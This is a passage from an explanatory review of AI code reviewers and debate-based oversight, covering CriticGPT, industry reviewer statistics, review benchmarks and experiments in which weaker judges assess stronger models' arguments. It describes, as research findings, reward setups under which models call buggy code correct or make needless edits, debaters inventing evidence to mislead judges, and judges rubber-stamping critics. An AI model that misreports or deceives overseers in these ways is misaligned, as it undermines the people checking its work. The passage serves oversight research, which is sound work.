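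People can remove some of these false alarms. In one condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. The reviews from these human-AI teams were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and much more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's reviews, though more than the unaided ones. For a given number of spurious claims, the teams covered more real problems than CriticGPT alone did at any length setting. However, raters did not clearly prefer the teams' reviews to CriticGPT's. They chose the teams' reviews over unaided human reviews 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's 63% of the time.

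These results come from short pieces of code. Answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), so even a long one was far smaller than the 4,000-line change. CriticGPT could not open other files or explore a repository, and the researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines. They also did not test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help would train a better code-writing model, or whether debate would work better than a single critique.

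### Critics trained by running code

Later researchers replaced some of the human ratings with programs that check the critic's claims. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a training task built from 7,358 buggy programs, each made by changing one place in a correct solution. To prove that a program is buggy, the model must give an input on which the program behaves differently from the correct version. Half of the training examples are correct programs, so that the model does not learn to call everything buggy. Before this training, the small model in the experiment labeled 62% of buggy programs and 29% of correct ones as buggy.

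The model gets a reward of 0.3 for calling any program correct, a larger reward for a valid failing input, and nothing for an invalid one. If the larger reward is 1, the model should report a bug only when it has more than a 30% chance of giving a valid input. This discourages false alarms, but also some honest reports. A model that is sure a program has a bug, but has only a 20% chance of finding an input that exposes it, gets a higher average reward by calling the program correct.

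Tests that check only the final program can also train models to make needless edits. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn to debug by earning a reward whenever the repaired program passes its tests. Pass rates rose, but the models also made more edits and wrongly identified bugs in correct code. The reward did not penalize needless edits as long as the program still worked. When the researchers added a reward for small edits that they had verified, the average edit shrank from 7–15 lines to 3, and the pass rate stayed about the same.

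*ExecuCritic* (2026) describes a critic whose reward depends on what happens when the program runs. Errors involving imports and library calls fell the most, by 34%, followed by crashes and type or numerical errors, which each fell by 28%. The method needs a set of tests for every training task, so it is hard to apply to documentation or refactoring.

For ordinary pull-request review, *Sphinx* (2026) uses a checklist of points that a good review should cover. A longer review is likely to cover more of these points, so the reward includes a penalty for length.

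### Reviewers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

By December 2025, OpenAI was running an automated reviewer on every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that, unlike CriticGPT, this reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities.

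The OpenAI team put precision before recall because engineers tend to ignore a reviewer that is often wrong. In their formula, a comment is worth making if

*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F* > 0

where *P* is the chance that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is the further damage from a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would cost 30 minutes later, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then comment only if it is at least 37.5% sure. A remark about style that would save two minutes is not worth making even if it is certainly right.

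For automated checks during the training of code-writing models, the team instead wants to catch as many mistakes as possible and can accept more false alarms, since no engineer has to read them.

OpenAI reports that engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of its AI reviewer's comments. For pull requests written entirely by Codex, its coding agent, the figure is 46%, compared with 53% for those written by people. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar figures as a sign that the reviewer still works on Codex's code. But a bug that both the reviewer and the engineer miss affects neither percentage. In another test, which covered only bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer's recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human code when it had less computation.

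Anthropic released its own reviewer in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents search a pull request at the same time, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found issues in 31% of changes under 50 lines and in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, where it found an average of 7.5 issues.

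Anthropic also states that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. InfoQ (2026) repeats this figure but attributes it to Anthropic. The true rate of false alarms is probably higher, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. Anthropic gives no figure for recall, so an average of 7.5 issues in a large change could be most of its bugs or only a few.

Google engineers built Sashiko, an AI code reviewer for the Linux kernel. Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) reports that they used it inside Google before releasing it in March 2026, and that it now covers every change sent to the kernel's mailing list. Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* describes an older Google system that suggests edits to resolve human reviewers' comments, so a person has already found the problem.

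Developers at Google used these edits for 7.5% of all reviewer comments, according to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026). The same paper mentions an automated reviewer at the appliance maker Beko, where developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved. The paper distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing a fault. A developer can, for example, close a discussion without fixing anything.

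Some engineers outside the AI laboratories have been much less willing to use a model's comments. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a six-week trial of RevMate, a review assistant, with 59 reviewers at two organisations. The reviewers directly adopted only 7% to 8% of about 1,600 comments. They adopted about 18% of comments on how the code was organised and 5% of comments on what it did. They were choosing comments to pass on to an author, so their figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

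*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a model that decides whether a change is safe enough to skip human review. The model must have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 for a change to skip review. Because no engineer reviews these changes, a missed bug leads directly to a false acceptance.

### Recall and precision across real repositories

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 review tools by what developers did after receiving their comments. A comment counted as correct if a developer made a change that addressed it. Precision was the share of a tool's comments that counted as correct, and recall was the share of developer-addressed issues that the tool had pointed out. Over a month in spring 2026, OpenAI's Codex reviewer had a precision of 66.1%. Claude had a recall of 46.0% and an F1 of 51.9%, which implies a precision of about 60%.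 Gemini's F1 was 52.8%. The highest recall of any tool was 49.9%.

Developers' actions are an imperfect measure, since people ignore some good advice and follow some bad advice. As a check, experts read 150 comments without knowing what the developers had done, and judged that 60.7% identified real issues. Tools whose comments the experts rated more highly also tended to have higher precision in the main comparison. The researchers excluded more than half of the pull requests in the original data because those showed no human activity after the automated review.

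Most of the researchers work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose review tools it ranks. The benchmark is still a better basis for comparing products than each company's own figures, because the same rules apply to every product.

F1 was nearly 28 percentage points lower for changes of at least 1,000 lines than for changes of at most 50, almost entirely because recall fell. These tools therefore miss the largest share of defects in large changes, such as one of 4,000 lines.

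In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on bugs that people had already confirmed and fixed. The agents reviewed pull requests from a set of 1,000 drawn from public repositories, and a bug counted as found if it was among an agent's five most serious findings. Claude Opus 5, the best model they tested, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged and 64.2% of those discovered only after the merge. Averaged across the two groups, it found 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

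Some of this improvement comes from reporting more findings. Opus 4.6 reported a little over two per review, while Opus 5 reported about six. If only the top finding counts, the average rises much less, from 36.2% to 42.3%. The benchmark does not measure false alarms, so it is unclear how many of the extra findings were real.

The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. Their results were up to 25.5% lower in two large private repositories, where only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public repositories. This difference explained only a fifth of the gap in results. The agents also rarely ran code to test their suspicions. Even Opus 5 did so in fewer than 10% of its steps.

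Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, but they did not observe such teams. By construction, people had caught all of the bugs found before merging and none of those found later, so the estimate adds the later bugs that the agent caught to the ones people caught. Real reviewers might pay less attention to the rest of the code once they have a list of comments. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor issues, but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

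Repeated searches can find more bugs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites an experiment on 1,000 pull requests in which combining several reviews raised F1 by up to 43.67%. Different models may also find different bugs. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same simple review system with three combinations of models, each found a different set of 48 out of 136 known issues. But only about one in six of that system's comments matched a known issue, so pooling all the comments from the three reviews would leave the engineer with many more to check.

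## Does debate help when the judge has not read the document?

Debate is meant to help an engineer decide which of many review comments to believe, but much of the early evidence comes from debates about short stories rather than code.

The stories come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words. When the set was built, some readers had 45 seconds with each text and others had as long as they wanted. Debate researchers mostly use questions that the hurried readers tended to get wrong and the unhurried ones got right. They keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. Most of the texts are old science fiction, so judges can't rely on what they already know. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's first estimate of the chance that a given answer was correct was between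 45% and 55%.

One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is to bring its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to bring them unharmed to bounty hunters. In the arguments Parrish and colleagues collected, both sides quoted the same line, where the ship's machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The side defending the correct answer took the line at face value, while the other argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged.

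A judge who can't open the story needs some protection against invented quotations. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a program checked whether each quotation exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labelled it verified or unverified. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations.

This check proves that the words are in the story, but not that the debater has understood them or that no other passage contradicts them. The best reply to the bounty-hunter argument is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which a judge without the story can't confirm. Code has the same problem, because an author could accurately quote a function that cleans file paths even if the program never calls it.

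### Two experiments where arguments did not help

In the first two experiments, the judges could read the story only briefly. Parrish and colleagues hired writers to argue for each answer in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations. They recruited 194 judges online. For some questions a judge had only the story, for others the story and the quotations, and for others the story, the quotations and the arguments.

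Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments. Pointing to the right passages therefore helped judges who had 90 seconds, but explaining the passages did not. A quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but those judges were as accurate as the rest.

This result may have occurred because the two arguments did not respond to each other. In their second experiment, Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments and gave every judge the quotations. Judges who also read the arguments and counter-arguments chose the right answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who had only the story and quotations. The difference was not statistically significant.

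The researchers then changed the payments so that judges were better off abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges were now wrong 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without. The arguments in a sample averaged more than 7 out of 10 for quality, so poor writing probably doesn't explain the lack of benefit. The two experiments didn't include consultancy, so they show only that written arguments didn't help judges who already had good quotations and a few minutes with the text.

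### Judges who could not open the story

Later experiments took the story away from the judges completely. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

| Experiment | Debaters or consultant | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | About 50% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | About 50% |
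| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | A model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The 50% in Michael and colleagues' rows comes from the judges' first estimates, because they did not test a separate group of unaided judges. Khan and colleagues measured the 60% for unaided people on a different set of 24 questions, so the comparison with their other figures is approximate.

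For their human debates, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The judge decided when to stop, which took an average of 2.7 rounds in debates and 4.0 in consultancies. The ten-point difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The conditions also changed over time, because the researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 and did not develop consultancy until June.

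Debate did better than consultancy even though it showed the judge less of the story. The two debaters together revealed 3.5% of it on average, while human consultants revealed 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent could have refuted it but didn't. A consultant has no opponent, so each claim needs more evidence.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time.

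Khan and colleagues improved their models' performance by having them write 16 versions of each speech. Another model, which had not seen the story, chose the version most likely to persuade the judge. The researchers limited the whole exchange to 900 words in both debate and consultancy, so that debate could not benefit from giving the judge more to read.

The judge became more accurate when this selection made debaters more persuasive, because the side with the right answer gained more from it. But the judge became less accurate when it made consultants more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suspect that their models already argued well for right answers, so the extra search mainly improved their arguments for wrong ones.

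The model judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story itself. Khan and colleagues measure how far each method closes the gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the story:

share of gap closed = (accuracy with help − accuracy without help) / (accuracy with story − accuracy without help)

For debate, this is (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62%. For consultancy, it is about 13%.

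The human judges also had a fairly good idea of when they were right. They were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. A reviewing team could use a confidence threshold like this to decide which cases need someone to read the whole document.

People may also gain more from debate than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with model judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. People corrected their judgements, but weaker models did not. These experiments also took account of judges' prior beliefs, whereas the judges of the science-fiction debates started with almost no opinion.

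### Fetching evidence and checking it

A debater can help a judge who has not read the story by finding the right passage. Khan and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving a model judge only the verified quotations, only the arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with the quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with the arguments alone. Adding the arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer.

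Model judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suggest that many of these questions may therefore be answerable from the opening speeches, in which case rebuttals would add little. They also note that people supervising advanced AI may have no tool as reliable as the quotation checker.

Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined all 161 wrong verdicts in their main experiment with human judges. In 74% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In 67% of those in debate, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. The opponent in a debate helped mainly by supplying passages that the other side would have left out.

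These results support adding a critic when an author would otherwise defend its work alone. They do not show that the author should then reply, because none of the experiments included single-model critique. In code review, a critic that searches the repository and quotes the faulty line may already provide most of the benefit that the second debater provided in these experiments.

Debate is harder to judge when the judge can't check the evidence at all. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) describes debates about images that the judge can't see. The judge has to rely on the debaters' descriptions, and the paper acknowledges that an eloquent model can mislead the judge by inventing a description. Khan and colleagues expect the same problem with stories if nobody verifies the quotations, since a debater could make up a different plot.

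### When the judge sees the same material

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results hold for other kinds of questions, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and four models of equal or lower ability acted as judges.

In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see: an article from QuALITY, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of a difficult science question. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy or alone, except that the weakest judge did no better with debate than alone. But every judge did best when it could read the text. A reviewer who has time to read the whole document should therefore do so, and debate is useful mainly when there isn't enough time or the document isn't available.

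The other six tasks hid nothing from the judge. Five were text-only and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic, hard science, and mathematics with code, while the sixth added images. Debate again beat consultancy, but it often failed to beat a judge working alone. On the five text tasks taken together, the results were:

- The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone than with debate.
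- GPT-3.5 did significantly better with debate.
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with debate.

On the image task, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could act as judge, there was no significant difference either.

The coding task involved far less code than a 4,000-line change. Kenton and colleagues had a model write 32 short Python programs for each school-level mathematics problem. They ran the programs and selected one that gave the correct number and one that didn't, and the judge had to pick the correct one. A wrong program might add two quantities where it should subtract them, so the task tests arithmetic reasoning more than the ability to find a defect in a large system. The significance tests covered the five text tasks as a group, so they can't show whether debate helped with code in particular.

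Khan and colleagues had seen similar failures in earlier trials. When GPT-4 acted as both debaters and judge, debate was less accurate than ordinary prompting on nine of ten standard tests. When two GPT-4 debaters argued before Claude 2, a weaker judge, the judge did no better than it did alone.

Some judges could not use a correct objection even when they had one. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on the logic task in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the real flaw, but the judge failed to act on it.

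These judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be better at weighing arguments. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly but not to judge debates. Elasky and colleagues have since compared the methods on code that the judge can see.

### Consultants who must be wrong half the time

The rule that a consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time greatly affects these results. On the tasks with a hidden article, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer 88% of the time when it answered the questions itself. A judge who believed everything the consultant said would therefore be right 88% of the time if the consultant could choose its answer, but only 50% of the time if the researchers assigned the answer.

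When Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with open debate on these tasks, consultancy gave the more accurate verdicts. On the tasks where the judge saw everything, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. Debate's advantage in overall accuracy therefore depended on forcing the consultant to argue for a wrong answer.

But debate was much better at catching wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones. In consultancy, the judge accepts 84 of the right answers and rejects 2 of the wrong ones, for 86 correct verdicts. In debate, the judge accepts 78 right answers and rejects 7 wrong ones, for 85. Debate is slightly less accurate overall, but it halves false acceptances, from 10 to 5. If the verdicts will be used to train the model, that may be worth rejecting 6 more right answers.

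For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused existing conversations, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given on its own. A consultant told it could choose its answer might argue differently.

Open consultancy is the closer comparison for code review when the author is trying to write sound code, because the author is then defending work it probably considers correct. If the author sometimes tries to deceive the reviewer, assigned consultancy is closer.

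### Errors in expert work

The experiments so far measure how often the judge picks the right answer, but a judge can reject flawed work for a bad reason. Studying this requires knowing where each flaw is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of detailed solutions and arguments in which experts or researchers have checked the errors. Recchia later worked on a study of debate itself, *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

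| Dataset | Material | Where the flaws come from | What the annotations contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems in mathematics, science, engineering and finance | A model altered a correct solution, and the researchers reviewed it | The faulty step and an explanation |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions, 222 of them considered reliable | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians' assessments of the answer |
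| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | Models argued for both answers to each question | A verdict on every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 questions in biology, chemistry and physics | A model drafted a deceptive solution, which experts usually revised | The first wrong step |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | A model planted a bug in about half of the programs | A failing test, and faults in arguments about the program |

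These solutions are much shorter than a 4,000-line change, but many are hard to check because they require specialist knowledge. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question and could look things up online. Even so, neither of the two clinicians gave the official answer for 97 of the 319 questions, and the researchers excluded those questions from their main results.

Experts also disagreed about individual errors. In the arguments about surgery, the two reviewers disagreed about whether there was a problem in 479 of 2,383 sentences, or about 20%. If a critic flags one of these sentences, it is unclear whether it has found a real flaw or raised a false alarm. Lawyers disagreed about contract law arguments too. Of 268 sentences, at least two of three lawyers objected to 104, and only one objected to another 45.

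Recchia and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on finding the errors. The models' performance varied widely between datasets. The researchers wanted this variation because a model that does poorly on a dataset can serve as the judge while a stronger one serves as the critic or debater. On some tasks, human experts still did better than the best model, but all five models date from early 2025 or before, so the experts' lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

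A judge who reaches the correct verdict on a program by accepting a faulty argument might still send the author to fix the wrong line. For each program in the programming dataset, GPT-4 wrote one argument that the program was correct and one that it was not, and programmers checked both. In 323 of the 648 cases, they found faults in the argument for the correct verdict.

Debate could encourage models to argue for the answer that is easiest to defend, even when another is more likely to be correct. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that has to predict the next word in a document. It may recognise the most likely word from many small patterns that it can't explain. If another word is easier to defend, a model rewarded for persuading the judge has a reason to choose that one. Similarly, an experienced reviewer might suspect a piece of code before they can say what is wrong with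 it. To find out whether debate rewards true objections or merely defensible ones, researchers have to check the debaters' claims against the known errors as well as count correct verdicts.

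## Does debate help when the judge can see the code?

In the experiments with hidden stories, debaters helped mainly by quoting passages that the judge could not look up. A code reviewer can usually open every file, so a critic has to do more than quote lines. Kenton and colleagues found that debate often did no better than a judge working alone when the judge and debaters had the same material. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested this again with harder problems, newer models and a critic that was free to agree with the author.

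### Two kinds of task and four formats

The code tasks were 976 problems from programming competitions. Each problem has a specification and a few sample inputs, and a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The other tasks were 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows several coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

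The researchers chose these tasks partly because their answer keys are reliable. Three months earlier, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did at least as well seeing only the proposed answers as they did with either method. On one popular set of Python tasks, the false-acceptance rate was 90% with debate and 30% without it. Elasky and colleagues attribute that gap to faulty specifications and tests. One task was to produce a series covering every day in a range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten days, but the test required nine, so it failed two reasonable programs that the judge had accepted. A later review, done mostly by models, flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in that set.

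In the new study, a strong model wrote a solution to each task. The same model, acting as critic, then read the solution and declared whether it agreed. The author and critic each gave two speeches, writing at the same time in each round, and neither could change its position. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

The researchers compared four formats:

- **Judge alone:** the judge sees the task and the solution (the paper's "openings-only consultancy").
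- **Consultancy:** the judge also reads the author's speeches in defence of the solution.
- **One critique:** the judge sees the solution and the critic's opening position, but no speeches.
- **Full debate:** the judge sees the solution, the critic's opening position and all the speeches.

In nearly every comparison, the solution was the same in all four formats, so differences in the verdicts came from the other material the judge read. The consultancy was open, so the consultant always defended its own answer.

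There were five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. On code, the stronger models solved 65% to 74% of the problems on their own, and the judges solved 52% to 65%. The gap was much wider on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

### Gains for some pairings and none for others

The main measure was macro-F1, because an author's defence tends to make judges more likely to accept answers. A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), gives the example of a judge that accepts every answer when 60.8% are right. That judge scores 0.608 on accuracy but only 0.378 on macro-F1.

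The table gives macro-F1 for each format. The mathematics results come from the June update.

| Task | Author and critic | Judge | Judge alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
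| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with the larger Qwen pair on code, by 14.0 with Gemini and by 15.7 with Opus. With gpt-oss on code the gain was 1.4 points, and with the smaller Qwen pair debate was 0.2 points worse. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the samples were large enough that a true gain of more than about 3 to 5 points probably would have been.

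Where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair on code, false acceptances fell from 16.0% of all tasks after consultancy to 8.7% after debate. About 26% of the solutions were wrong, so the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell from roughly 61% to 33%. False acceptances fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of tasks with Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus. False rejections did not rise in any of the three comparisons.

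Comparisons with a judge working alone give less consistent results. Opus 4.5 judging alone wrongly rejected 21.0% of the puzzle answers and wrongly accepted 16.0%. With one critique, false rejections fell to 0.8%, but false acceptances rose to 19.2%. The critic helped this judge mostly by confirming correct answers, which would not help a reviewer who is mainly worried about missed flaws.

Debate also uses more computation than consultancy, which might explain its lead. To test this, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants, each defending its own solution to the same code problem. The second consultant made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the smaller pair, so the extra advocacy did not produce the gain that debate did.

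On mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points with the larger Qwen pair and by 6.4 with gpt-oss. But consultancy was a weak baseline here, because in all three pairings the judge did worse after reading the author's defence than after reading only the solution. Compared with the judge alone, full debate was 4.9 points better with the larger Qwen pair, almost the same with gpt-oss, and 5 points worse with the smaller Qwen pair.

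The mathematics scores also depend only on final answers, which Elasky and colleagues had given in May as a reason to leave mathematics out. In one pilot debate, the author claimed that the answer to a puzzle about 25 students and some candy was 300. The critic checked the arithmetic and agreed, but the official answer was different. In another, the critic approved the central step without testing it, but would still get full credit because the final number was right.

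### A simpler prompt and a stronger judge

The judge's original instructions were to trace the program on an example, treat the author's defence as biased, reject only if it had an input that made the program fail, and lean towards acceptance when in doubt. The researchers later removed these instructions and reran the judge on the same code debates. They also tried replacing the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played author and critic.

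| Judge | Prompt | Judge alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

The simpler prompt cut debate's lead over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3. Debate did no worse with the simpler prompt, but the original had lowered the judge's performance in the formats without a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate for this pair. They did not try the simpler prompt on the puzzles, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there may also depend on the prompt.

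Simplifying the prompt does not always help. With gpt-oss as the judge, it lowered macro-F1 in every format, by 2.4 to 6.9 points, partly because the judge returned more verdicts that the software could not read. Debate still had no significant lead over consultancy.

With the stronger judge, debate's lead shrank to 3.3 points under the original prompt and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 under the simpler one. A team with access to a strong critic could therefore get much of the benefit by using that model as the judge. Debate is more useful when the team needs a different judge, such as a person or a weaker model that it trusts more.

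### When the critic is worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

The first condition is stricter than it may sound, because a critic that checks solutions well doesn't help a judge that checks them equally well. Every model in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the models in pairings where debate failed. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the tasks could classify 76% to 91% of solutions correctly.

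The researchers measured the second condition by having Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The next table shows both conditions for the original five pairings. The critics' scores are calculated from the published counts of their right and wrong positions.

| Author and critic / judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge alone | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
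|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge and the judge kept checking. In the last two, the critic offered little or no advantage, and the judge checked less once it could read a critic's opinion. In every pairing, either both conditions were met or neither was, so the study can't show whether one alone would be enough. Because there were only five pairings, the researchers call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis. They suggest testing for both conditions on a small labelled sample before relying on debate.

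The checking rates are approximate, because each rests on 51 to 89 verdicts and no person verified Claude's readings. The rate for gpt-oss may also be low simply because the judge had nothing to check in the format with one critique. In the one gpt-oss debate that the paper prints in full, the critic's opening position is only that it disagrees, with no reasons, though this debate may not be typical.

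High checking rates do not prove that the judge thought for itself, either. In the follow-up post, Elasky and colleagues compare the judge's recall, roughly how often it reached the right verdict, in cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong:

- With the larger Qwen pair, recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong.
- With gpt-oss, it fell from 0.903 to 0.564.
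- With the smaller Qwen pair, it fell from 0.775 to 0.522.

They conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, even though it was instructed to verify the solution for itself. Some of the drop must come from question difficulty, because a strong critic is wrong mostly on hard questions, where the judge would struggle anyway. For the same reason, the three pairings can't be compared with one another.

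On code, the larger Qwen critic scored about 0.86 by itself, and the judge that read its critique scored 0.85. Replacing that judge with a much stronger one changed the score by only 0.001. A team could have skipped the judge and used the critic's opinion as the verdict. The main reason to have a separate judge is to catch the critic's mistakes, and the judge's written checks seem to have done little of that.

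### Rebuttals changed almost nothing

In the three pairings where debate helped, a single critique did as well as the full debate. The judge gave the same verdict in both formats on 99.2% of tasks with Gemini, 96.3% with the larger Qwen pair and 94.1% with Opus. The differences in macro-F1 were not statistically significant.

The rebuttals had more effect on the weakest judge but barely changed its accuracy. With the smaller Qwen pair on code, they turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but the share of wrong verdicts fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

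A single critique is also cheaper than a full debate. With the larger Qwen pair, each task cost about 2.1 cents with one critique and 5.9 cents with full debate, not counting the original solution. With Opus, each task cost $0.76 with one critique and $1.55 with full debate, compared with $0.43 for the judge alone.

This may be partly because a critic's opening can already be a thorough review. In one of the code debates described below, the critic worked through five inputs step by step before any speeches began. The debaters also had little room to correct themselves, since neither could change its position. A rebuttal round might be more useful if the critic could withdraw a mistaken objection or the author could concede a bug. Even so, the result agrees with earlier work on CriticGPT, where one critic helped people find bugs without any reply from the author.

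### Three judgements in detail

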